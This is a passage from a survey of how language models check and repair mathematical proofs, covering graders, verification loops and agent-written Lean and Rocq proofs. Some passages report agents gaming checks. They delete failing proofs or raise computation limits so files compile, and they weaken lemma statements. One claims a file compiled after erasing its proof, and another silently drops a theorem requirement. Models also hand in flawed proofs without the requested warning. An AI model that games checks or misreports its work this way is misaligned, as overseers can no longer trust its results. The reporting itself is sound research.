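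Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast in four small open reasoning models. They planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the models' reasoning. The three DeepSeek models seldom remarked on the error, and their reasoning usually ended in a wrong result. Yet on school problems they gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, so they had detected the error internally without writing it down. When the models' reasoning went wrong without a planted error, they rarely gave the right final answer. The model with the highest rate recovered in this way in 1.9% of all attempts, or about one in nine of the attempts in which its reasoning had gone wrong. The other models recovered from a smaller share of their bad attempts.

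Long reasoning often includes text that looks like checking, but in two 2025 studies this checking rarely corrected a wrong answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that eight reasoning models spent between 17% and 48% of their tokens reviewing an answer after first reaching it. More than 90% of these reviews confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reviewing raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points overall. The models also reviewed easy problems more than hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

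The study by Kang and colleagues does not count corrections a model makes before giving its first answer, and these may matter more than later ones. Its setup is closer to what happens when a mathematician receives a complete proof from a model and asks it to check the proof again.

### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

The proof-writing tests of Arkoudas and Batzoglou also help show whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. The researchers returned to nine leading models' proofs for the 300 problems about pebbles, colours and pigeons, picked one logically wrong step from each proof that had any, and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed from the cited facts. The models rejected all of these steps and gave a correct counterexample each time. Their average difficulty ratings for these questions ranged from 1.15 to 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial)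 to 5 (very hard).

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, derived A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10". This is the same fallacy as "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained". Gemini may have confused "if A4 then A10" with the premise just before it, "if not A4 then not A10", which would have justified the step. But it also derived a contradiction from A6 and "not A7", which do not conflict.

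Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and measure it with an Epistemic Stability Index. Let x be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects. Then:

```
ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5x) / log(6)
```

A model that never contradicts itself scores 1, and one that contradicts itself in every proof scores 0. Because of the logarithm, even a little inconsistency lowers the score sharply. The number 5 is adjustable and controls how sharply.

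| Model | Proofs with a step it rejects, out of 300 | Share | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

GPT-5.2 has an index of 0.62, which means that 19% of its proofs contain a step that contradicts the model's own judgement. Arkoudas and Batzoglou misread this as nearly 40%. They also write that more than half of these models include such a step in most of their proofs, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 do. Leaving a proof empty also improves a model's score, because an empty proof contains no bad steps. This helps o3, which left many proofs empty.

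The errors seem to occur because the models fail to apply logic they know while writing a long proof, since a model that can produce a counterexample on request knows the relevant rule. But repairing the proof is much harder than recognising a bad step. Many of these problems need a hidden counting argument, and a model that hasn't found it may write down A15 because it can't continue otherwise. If it then rejects the step, it is stuck in the same place. This may also be why Tsui's models caught so few of their natural errors even in the user's message, where they had to find the mistake in a whole solution and then reach the right answer.

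Models should find and fix their mistakes more easily in a tedious but straightforward proof, because a correct next step exists and the model probably knows it. One could have the model check each step of its finished proof in a separate call, but this can produce false alarms. If the model wrongly rejects just 1% of sound steps, a correct 200-step proof has about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, and the model will then try to fix a step that was already correct.

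Checking each step in isolation also catches only mistakes that look wrong in isolation, and the one in the e × 0 line does not. Arkoudas and Batzoglou remark that an unstable model is easier to correct than one whose errors are part of a settled view. The e × 0 mistake is part of the settled view that anything times zero is zero.

### Admitting failure

A model that can't repair its proof may not say so. Lemmata's *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, a blog post, reports a small test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the twelve problems of two olympiads. The instructions told the model to end with "A complete proof was not found" if it could not prove the statement. It proved three problems, admitted failure on three, and handed in a faulty proof without the warning on the other six.

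The blogger then pasted each of the nine unflagged proofs into a fresh session and asked whether it was largely complete. Gemini passed the three good proofs and found significant gaps in four of the six bad ones. Tsui made the same change, moving text from the model's own answer into a user's message, and it seems to have helped here too. OpenAI's o3-mini also had six unreported failures, and a fresh session caught one of them. These results come from a dozen problems graded by one blogger, so they illustrate the behaviour but are little evidence of how common it is.

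Reports of failure can also be wrong. On one of the 300 logic problems, GPT-5.2 answered that the theorem was false and gave a supposed counterexample, although the theorem was true. A user without a checker might have dropped a correct lemma because of that answer. On another problem, o3 accurately reported that it had failed, returning an empty proof with the explanation that the problem was too complex to solve within the constraints.

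### Whether newer models do better

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on a set of competition problems, models that reason at length recovered from 40.8% of the failures in their reasoning, against 17.8% for ordinary models. Most failures still went uncorrected, and on a test of logical reading comprehension the ordinary models recovered more often. These results support a weaker claim than that of the programmer who praised GPT‑5.5's improved self-correction in May 2026.

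Stability also improved quickly. The share of proofs containing a step that the model itself would reject fell from 53% with GPT-5 to 19% with GPT-5.2 a few months later. But this is progress in making fewer mistakes, rather than in finding and fixing them. Both models recognised all of their sampled errors when shown them in isolation, yet had left them in the proof. Users would notice little difference between the two kinds of progress, since both leave fewer mistakes in the finished proof.

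Small open models remain poor at monitoring themselves. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (November 2026) tested four of them, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that they solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the text pointed to the location of the error. They did change course when an outside monitor inserted a statement of low confidence. These models are well behind the state of the art, and none of the measurements here includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The programmer's impression, which is not a measurement, may well be right for such models.

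The larger gains in 2026 came from giving models something to check their work against. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) have a model break its solution into a list of claims and check them in order, with the help of programs for algebra, logic and exact arithmetic. If a claim fails, the model rewrites the solution from that point. The list includes claims that nothing has been left out, which matter because many proofs by cases fail by missing a case. If a solver works through x² = 4 and keeps only the root 2, substituting 2 into the equation reveals no problem, but the claim "these are all the solutions of x² = 4" fails.

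Across four models and five sets of problems, the method averaged 63.8% accuracy, against 50.3% for the best competing method. Zou and colleagues also prove that a solution is correct and complete if the claims cover everything that matters and every check is reliable. About 36% of the answers were still wrong, which suggests how often one of those conditions fails. Many steps in a proof can't be checked by any algebra program, so a model has to check them, possibly a different one. Models can disagree about such steps. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof-writing system on an open problem, and one model approved three supposed solutions that a GPT model had rejected.

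## When one model checks another's proof

When two models disagree about a proof, the user learns that something needs a closer look. Asking one model to grade another's proof has therefore become a common way to check work that nobody has time to read. The grader receives the problem and the proof, and in many tests also a reference solution known to be correct and a marking scheme that gives points for each part. It returns an explanation and either a score, usually from 0 to 7 as at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

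Researchers rate a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on the same proofs. Plain accuracy can mislead because wrong proofs often outnumber correct ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) uses a benchmark in which experts failed 659 of 1,000 olympiad proofs, so a grader that rejected everything would be right 66% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts and the share of wrong proofs that it rejects. A grader that rejects everything then scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Self-consistency is the share of proofs on which a grader gives the same verdict every time, usually over three tries. It does not measure correctness, since a grader that accepts everything is perfectly consistent.

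Human experts don't always agree on marks either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts mark 48 of the solutions. The experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Even so, they agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 models agreed with the human marks.

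### Small graders and large ones

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compared two of the strongest commercial models of early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. All six graded three collections of model-written olympiad proofs without a reference solution, which someone who wants a new lemma checked would also lack.

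Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed more in self-consistency, by up to about 25 percentage points. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from wrong proofs, which the smaller models accepted 13.3 points more often on average. Smaller and larger models rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate.

The instructions mattered more than the size of the model. A prompt telling the grader to evaluate the proof strictly, step by step, cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model began to reject correct proofs. With ordinary instructions, graders tended to accept flawed proofs instead. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, the proof's case analysis was incomplete, and the model invented the missing justification and passed the proof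 without mentioning the gap.

To test whether the small models could detect such errors at all, the researchers had Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, write and refine 12 prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. For 137 of 140 wrong proofs, at least one of these prompts led the model to the actual error, which another model had identified using the reference solution. With the strictest prompt alone, it found the error in only 108. Another prompt made use of the model's habit of filling gaps by asking it to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair required a real change.

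Prompts this suspicious also reject many correct proofs, so the researchers searched again for a balanced set of prompts. The resulting method calls the model 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as a check that every cited theorem's conditions hold. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve. On one of the collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, which put it level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On another collection, GPT-OSS-120B with the same set still accepted 14% of wrong proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%.

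A reference solution helps small models too. With one in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5% of the 200 proofs in Grayzel's sample and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5%, so there was no measurable gap between them. The 200 verdicts cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

### What the best graders let through

Models score lower when they check proofs in harder mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., July 2026) contains 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral qualifying exam level. Experts marked each proof and identified the first error that invalidated it. The researchers chose to keep proofs on which a smaller grader gave mixed verdicts, so the rates below are probably worse than on a typical batch.

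| Grader | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of the wrong proofs. GPT-5.5 caught far more of them, but it gave the wrong reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs, but an author who repairs the step GPT-5.5 wrongly named will leave the real error in place.

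About two thirds of the wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained reasoning errors, meaning unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims or miscalculations. Another 22% were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps. One would expect these errors in a long routine proof. GPT-5.5 made relatively few of them in its own proofs, which failed mostly because it misread the problem or chose the wrong approach. So a model may overlook a mistake in someone else's proof even if it seldom makes that mistake itself.

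GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them for minor issues such as a conventional omission or unusual notation. Checkers may be especially likely to accept flawed proofs or reject sound ones when the argument is repetitive, as in a long case analysis full of "likewise". *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which a cheaper checker disagreed with GPT-5.4. In ten cases, the cheaper checker had accepted a solution that left out an important step. In two, it had rejected a sound argument for using the same pattern of reasoning several times without spelling out the analogy.

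### Proofs with an exact verdict

Unlike expert marks, the verdict on a formal proof is not debatable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used this in the proof-checking part of ProofGrid, which includes 300 short proofs in NDL, their tiny logical language. The proofs have a median length of 29 lines, and half are correct. A model must say whether each proof is correct and, if not, find the first error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 94% of the proofs, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 92%. Weak models could hardly do the task. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, and GPT-4o was right about whether a proof was correct 51% of the time.

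A further 50 proofs are between 720 and 987 lines long, with assumptions nested inside assumptions. A theorem prover wrote them all, and the researchers then inserted a single error in each of nine. When asked whether each proof was correct, Opus 4.5 scored 69%, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. Approving every proof would have scored 82%. Since only nine proofs were wrong, GPT-5.4 must have rejected well over a dozen correct ones. This is the closest available test of grading tedious work, because every inference is elementary and the rules fit in the prompt, but it is small and the models had no tools.

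The models' ranking at checking proofs did not match their ranking at writing them. Opus 4.5 came first at checking but last of these four models at filling gaps in proofs, where GPT-5.4 had beaten GPT-5.2. Kong and colleagues found that models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting wrong ones, but were often too strict with correct ones, so writing ability only weakly predicted overall grading ability.

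Some graders apply the same rule differently from one proof to the next. GPT-5 rejected one proof for an unstated removal of a double negation, then accepted an identical step in another. A user who has a long proof checked in pieces could get verdicts based on different standards.

### What remains after checking

The residual error rate depends on the share q of proofs that are wrong before checking, the detection rate d (the share of wrong proofs that the grader rejects) and the false rejection rate f:

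```
residual error rate = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f))
```

With q = 0.2, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a batch of 100 proofs contains 20 wrong ones, of which 2 pass, and 80 correct ones, of which 72 pass. The residual error rate is 2/74, or 2.7%.

If the user sends those 74 proofs to a second grader with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first grader's, it passes on average 0.2 of the 2 wrong proofs and 64.8 of the 72 correct ones. The error rate among the accepted proofs falls from 2.7% to 0.3%. If the two graders' errors are fully correlated, the second grader passes all 74 proofs, so the user pays for more grading and the rate stays at 2.7%. If the second grader misses half of the wrong proofs it receives, the rate falls to about 1.5%. The benefit of a second grader therefore depends almost entirely on how often it misses the errors that the first one missed.

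### How often graders miss the same mistakes

In Grayzel's study, three cheap models each graded all 1,000 olympiad proofs with access to a reference solution. The counts below are estimates calculated from the published rates.

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted, out of 659 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 28% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 3 | 0.5% |
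| All three, as measured | 45 | 6.8% |

Of the 63 wrong proofs that got past DeepSeek, 45 also got past both of the others, although three different companies had built the models. Requiring all three to agree lowered the residual error rate only from 18.5% to 14.5%, or about one in seven. (That is high partly because two thirds of the proofs were wrong to begin with. If one fifth had been wrong, the same three graders would have left about 2%.)

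The true overlap may be smaller. Grayzel counted a proof as wrong if its human score was 5 or less, and experts often differ by a point, so in some of the 45 cases the three models may have been right and the expert too harsh. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 3 and 45.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader and accepted a proof only if all eight of its attempts approved. This raised the share of wrong proofs rejected from 77% for a single attempt to 85%. If the attempts had been independent, they would have accepted only about one wrong proof in 128,000, not 15% of them, and only 19% of correct proofs, not 79%. The eight attempts must therefore have agreed on most proofs.

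Varying the instructions somewhat reduces the overlap in mistakes. In the study of small graders, running the best single prompt 12 times gave lower balanced accuracy and self-consistency than using the varied set. Varying the model should help more, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on general tests and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Two leading models may therefore share more mistakes than two mediocre ones, even if each makes fewer.

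In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist who used one model to look for flaws in another's proofs warns that this check would miss a flawed lemma that both models accept. The e × 0 line of the simplifier proof could be such a case.

### Grading its own work

A model that grades its own proof in a fresh session may still favour it, even though nothing in the conversation identifies the proof as its own. Lemmata gives a small example from early 2025, a proof by OpenAI's o3-mini about whole-number solutions of an equation with an exponent n. The proof used an argument for n ≥ 2 that works only for n ≥ 3. In four fresh sessions, o3-mini gave the proof full marks every time, whereas DeepSeek's R1 found the flaw twice. R1 in turn graded a sketchy proof of its own leniently, while o3-mini objected to that proof all four times.

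*QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports the same experience on research problems. When one model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, it accepted flawed ones more often, so the developers made the checking stage more independent. The paper gives no figures.

How much a model favours its own work, or that of its developer's other models, varies a good deal. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that o4-mini gave proofs by OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than human marks would justify, while o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer. *K-Bench* (2026) covers scientific tasks rather than proofs. It takes the gap between the score a model gives itself and the scores it gives others, then subtracts the same gap as measured by the other graders, to remove the effects of strictness and real differences in quality. Grok 4.5 favoured itself by 0.11 points and GPT-5.6-Sol by 0.83, about twice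 the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard.

On formal proofs, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found no clear bias in models toward their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own wrong proofs slightly less often than o3's. o3 accepted its own wrong proofs 33 percentage points more often than Gemini's, but there were so few examples that chance could explain the difference. Checking proofs with another developer's model takes little extra effort and avoids this possible bias.

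### Write, check, repeat

In many systems, an author model writes a proof, a grader model looks for errors, and the author revises until the grader approves. False rejections are especially harmful here, as they are when a model revises its own work.

Several systems deal with this by checking the objections as well. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a grader that analyses each proof several times, since more attempts find more real flaws. Each reported flaw is then assessed separately, because judging a stated objection is easier than finding one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, which divides the work in the same way. One agent goes through the proof piece by piece and proposes errors, and another classifies each as not real, minor or substantial.

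A system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also confirms flaws before reporting them. In a small test, it found the fatal flaw in all ten wrong proofs and accepted eight of eleven correct ones. It rejected the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. One of these proofs inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix although the stated condition allowed them to be zero. Experts accepted the proof because those entries are positive in practice. This is the same problem as the simplifier's division, and the system was arguably right to flag it.

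Each retry gives these loops another chance to accept a wrong proof, a more basic weakness that better graders don't remove. Suppose the 100 proofs in the earlier example are attempts at 100 lemmas, of which the author model can prove 80 and will never prove the other 20. With one attempt per lemma, the grader accepts 72 correct proofs and 2 wrong ones. If the loop instead makes up to ten attempts at each lemma and stops at the first acceptance, almost all of the 80 provable lemmas end with a correct proof. Each of the other 20 has a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of ending with a wrong proof that the grader accepts, which adds up to about 13 wrong proofs. The residual error rate rises from 2.7% to 14%, and with fifty attempts it reaches 20%.

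The grader is no worse than before, but the loop keeps retrying the lemmas whose proofs it rejects, and soon the only ones left are those the author can't prove. The loop can then finish only if the grader misses a mistake. The same thing can happen with real models. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 graded 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard olympiad problems. It accepted seven, all of them wrong. At that rate, a loop allowed 24 attempts at such a problem would have about a 98% chance of accepting a wrong proof.

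That calculation treats the attempts as unrelated, but in a loop each revision responds to the grader's last objection. This helps if the author repairs the argument, but does harm if the author only removes what the grader objected to, for instance by replacing an explicit false claim with "a routine calculation shows". Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, point out that a grader that is reliable on single proofs can therefore still accumulate false acceptances when an author keeps adapting to it.

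Their remedy is to raise the standard for acceptance as the number of allowed attempts grows. They use past runs, in which someone has established which proposals were correct, to convert the grader's latest scores into an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal therefore has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. In the simplest version, a loop that allows ten attempts and accepts only e-values of at least 200 has at most a 10/200, or 5%, chance of accepting a wrong proposal, however the author adapts. With a hundred attempts, the same guarantee requires a threshold of 2,000.

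Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on protein design, where a slower, more accurate program can supply the true verdicts. For informal proofs, an expert would have to read and judge many past attempts, including failed ones. The guarantee holds only for new runs that resemble the old ones, so changing the author model, grader or subject means collecting new verdicts.

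## How much human direction long proof projects need

When an agent writes a proof, checks it and retries, the main weakness is that a wrong proof can eventually pass the check. A proof assistant removes this weakness because its kernel is no more likely to accept a wrong proof on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the agent can safely retry for hours. But the agent still needs a statement to prove and a method to follow, and in a project of thousands of lines, something has to determine what it works on next. The amount of this direction that has to come from a person changed a good deal between 2025 and late 2026.

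### What people decide in advance

Most projects leave the choice of definitions and theorem statements to people, because the kernel checks a proof only against the statement it receives. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a formal library for a branch of algebra. People chose the targets, definitions and conventions, and agents wrote all the Lean code. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) set out to formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. They wrote its statement using only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so that the agent could not make the theorem trivially true with a convenient definition of its own. They gave Claude Code the statement and a textbook proof to follow, and after nine active days it had a complete formal proof of about 5,000 lines.

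The agent wrote 62 definitions of its own. The Lean expert who reviewed them, one of the two authors, approved of only one. Many were too narrow to reuse, and some just gave a new name to an expression like "n is less than the dimension of X". The theorem is still proved, but anyone who wants to build on the project will have to redo much of it. After a week of review and two weeks of revision, the agents had made every change the expert requested in the theorem statements, but the definitions had not improved.

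People also impose rules, because an agent that has to make a file compile can do so without completing the proof, by adding an axiom (a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof) or deleting the proof that fails. *Role reversal* (Huỳnh Trần Khanh, 2025), a post on a Lean forum, describes an early defence against both. Google's Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof in ordinary language, and GPT-5 turned it into Lean under instructions not to declare new axioms. Whenever GPT-5 deleted the whole proof, Huỳnh Trần Khanh stopped it and restored the text, then fixed the remaining errors by hand.

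By August 2026 some projects used scripts to police agents. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which covers proofs about a data-compression library, describes scripts that run before or after an agent's actions and can block them. One stops agents from opening machine-generated files of about 100,000 lines, which would only fill up their working memory. When a proof took too long to check, agents sometimes wrongly blamed the software and tried to get around it, so another script reminds them that the proof is at fault. Agents may not change the trusted specifications, and a person reviews any correction to them.

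Ilin and Nugent arrived at a similar rule. Lean rejects a proof if checking it exceeds a set limit on computation, and for several days their agent kept raising that limit, at times to 64 times the default. One of them then told it to keep optimizing until everything compiled within the default. Removing the higher limits raised the number of unfinished places from 3 to 24, and the agent recovered partly by splitting large proofs into smaller lemmas. After that, they never allowed it to raise the limit.

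A model barred from adding axioms can still avoid the hard part of a proof. In *Assuming You Knew* (2026), an expert working alone with Claude Code found that the model measured progress by finished proofs. To finish more of them, it strengthened the assumptions of its lemmas or moved the hard part of a proof into a separate lemma. Every proof passed the checker, but the skipped work still had to be done wherever the project needed the lemma.

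People can put corrections they keep repeating into a file that the agent reads in every session. *EconCSLib* (2026), on formalizing economics papers, lists instructions that began as repeated corrections, such as distinguishing finished results from partial and conditional ones. The agent in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* had a guide to proof style and to efficient use of the proof assistant. In the vertex algebra project, agents had to record every dead end, with its counterexample, so that later agents would not try it again.

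Someone also has to divide the work, usually by leaving placeholders for later. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) compares how people and agents treat these placeholders. People use them to postpone steps, whereas agents treat each one as a request to fill it. This is what the person wants if the step is merely tedious, but the agent's work may be wasted if the person postponed the step because its statement might still change.

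### Supplied context and proof length

In *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) measured how much it helps to give a model the right material. They took two finished Rocq projects, removed the proofs and asked five models to write them again. The hs-to-coq project contributed 187 theorems about basic functions of the programming language Haskell. Verdi contributed 579 theorems about distributed systems, which are programs that run on several machines and exchange messages. Each model had one attempt per theorem and saw no error messages.

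The researchers varied two kinds of context: the part of the file before the theorem, and a list of the definitions and lemmas that the original proof used.

| Project and model | Both | Preceding file only | Lemma list only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hs-to-coq, o4-mini | 52% | 43% | 43% | 28% |
| hs-to-coq, GPT-4o | 49% | 44% | 39% | 26% |
| Verdi, o4-mini | 30% | 31% | 21% | 8% |
| Verdi, GPT-4o | 31% | 29% | 20% | 7% |

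On Verdi, context roughly quadrupled the success rate, and the preceding part of the file alone helped about as much as both kinds of context together. In one case, o4-mini replaced a 29-tactic proof with four tactics because the theorem just before it in the file was its contrapositive ("if not B, then not A" instead of "if A, then B").

The lemma list helps the model more than it seems to, because it comes from a finished proof and so identifies lemmas that work. Someone proving a new theorem has no such list. The preceding file is easier to supply in practice, but it can also contain hints. In a finished project, the lemmas just before a theorem are often there because its proof needs them.

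Success fell as the original proofs got longer, although models occasionally completed proofs of more than 20 tactics. Proof length probably explains part of the gap between the projects, because 56% of the proofs in hs-to-coq have fewer than five tactics, compared with 23% in Verdi, where about a fifth have 25 or more. Some of the longer Verdi proofs that the models produced matched the published ones exactly and may have come from memory, so the results on long proofs may somewhat overstate the models' ability.

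### A type soundness proof in 189 tasks

An agent can search a project for context and read error messages itself. In *Agentic Proof Automation*, Xu and Odersky (2026) used agents this way to prove type soundness, which means that programs that pass a language's type checker do not go wrong when they run. Types in their language, System Capless, also record which resources, such as a file or the console, a value may use, so the theorem also guarantees that a program uses only the resources its type mentions. The finished Lean project has over 14,000 lines.

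People wrote the definitions, stated most of the theorems and suggested strategies, and agents wrote the proof scripts. The agents used general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT Codex 5.1, with one added tool that compiles a file and shows each error next to the code that caused it. Xu and Odersky manually divided 58 sessions into 189 tasks, each starting with a request from a person.

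| Kind of task | Tasks | Completed | Needed a person | Average runs of the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | 51 | 41 | 20% | 8.3 |
| Repair proofs after a change | 48 | 43 | 8% | 4.9 |
| Reorganise definitions and proofs | 35 | 28 | 23% | 6.6 |
| State a theorem from a description and prove it | 23 | 20 | 35% | 8.3 |
| Answer a question | 21 | 21 | 0% | 0.3 |
| Routine chores | 11 | 11 | 9% | 2.1 |
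| All | 189 | 164 | 16% | 5.9 |

The agents completed 87% of the tasks, some only after a person gave hints or edited the code. A person stepped in on about 31 tasks, so the agents must have completed at least 133 (70%) alone. Questions and chores also raise the average. The agents completed 84% of the 157 tasks that involved proofs, and about one in five of those tasks needed human help.

Repairs went best because the broken proof shows what its writer intended. Agents needed the most help turning a description into a formal statement, since the person often had to clarify what the theorem should state.

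One typical request was just "prove" followed by the name of a theorem relating two descriptions of how programs run. The agent chose induction, found the lemmas it needed and set out the cases. Lean rejected the first 17 versions and accepted the 18th, which was 240 lines long. The proof was tedious but straightforward, and the agent completed it with no human direction after the initial prompt.

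Another request was to repair a file after Xu and Odersky had added memory cells that programs can read and change. The agent fixed ten problems in 14 minutes but left one theorem unproved. It reported that the theorem could not hold because the new rules let a program read cells outside its permitted set. The person agreed and told it to correct the rules.

The agents also kept misusing a Lean command that names unnamed facts. The command starts from the bottom of the list, but they used it as if it started at the top, despite repeated corrections and a standing instruction. They sometimes re-proved lemmas that already existed, and often got lost if a proof needed new auxiliary lemmas and nobody had divided it into stages. When asked to discuss the design of the language, they agreed with whatever the person proposed.

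The success rate also depends on how the person divided the work. An expert who knows what an agent can handle will assign pieces of about that size, and a worse division would have led to more failures with the same models.

### A compiler proof modelled on an older one

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes one large proof about CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. At one stage the compiler can rewrite a program in either continuation-passing style (CPS) or administrative normal form (ANF). In CPS, every function receives the rest of the computation as an extra input. In ANF, every intermediate result has a name, so f(g(x)) becomes "let r be g(x), then f(r)". Human experts had already spent several months proving the CPS version correct. Somebody had started proving the ANF version correct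 but had given up.

Paraskevopoulou first asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to finish the abandoned proof, which had about 1,200 lines. It made some progress, then stalled and cycled through similar failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou then started from scratch and told the model to follow the technique and structure of the CPS proof, and this worked. The model and the theorem were the same, so the difference presumably came from having a complete proof to imitate instead of a fragment that might have taken the wrong approach. However, the comparison rests on only one attempt of each kind.

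The main theorem has thirteen cases. The agent wrote the statements and an outline, quickly proved the trivial cases, and worked through the rest one by one, stating lemmas and leaving placeholders. Paraskevopoulou chose the next case each time. Once every case had a sketch, the agent had to fill the gaps inside the cases before proving the lemmas they relied on.

| Part of the proof | CPS, by people | ANF, by the agent | Compiler runs for ANF |
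|---|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | 2,243 lines | 4,755 lines | 515 |
| Independence from the choice of names | 1,860 | 1,914 | 141 |
| Link to the program that does the rewriting | 763 | 864 | 132 |
| Top-level theorems | 428 | 250 | 28 |
| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 | |

The work took about 96 hours over five days, and the agent was active for about 63 of those hours. Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts, supervising between other jobs, and did not record how many hours the supervision took. The comparison with the human experts' "several months" favors the agent, because the experts also had to invent the technique.

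Many prompts only named the next lemma or told the agent to continue ("Carry on please"). A few contained mathematics. For example, when a list could contain the same variable twice, Paraskevopoulou worked out why the matching values must agree and asked the agent to check the idea before using it. Other prompts corrected mistakes. The agent's first main theorem did not allow for further code running after the translated expression, so the proof for a large expression could not have used the results for its parts. At another point the agent reported that a file compiled, and Paraskevopoulou had to point out that it compiled because the agent had erased the proof.

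The most worrying intervention concerned programs that never finish. The usual way to handle them requires the translated program to take at least as many steps as the original, but ANF can reduce the number of steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original and two after translation. The agent removed the requirement from the statement and proved what was left, without reporting the problem. The change was noticed only when a later theorem needed the requirement. The agent then explained the obstacle correctly, with a counterexample, and the final theorem covers only programs that finish.

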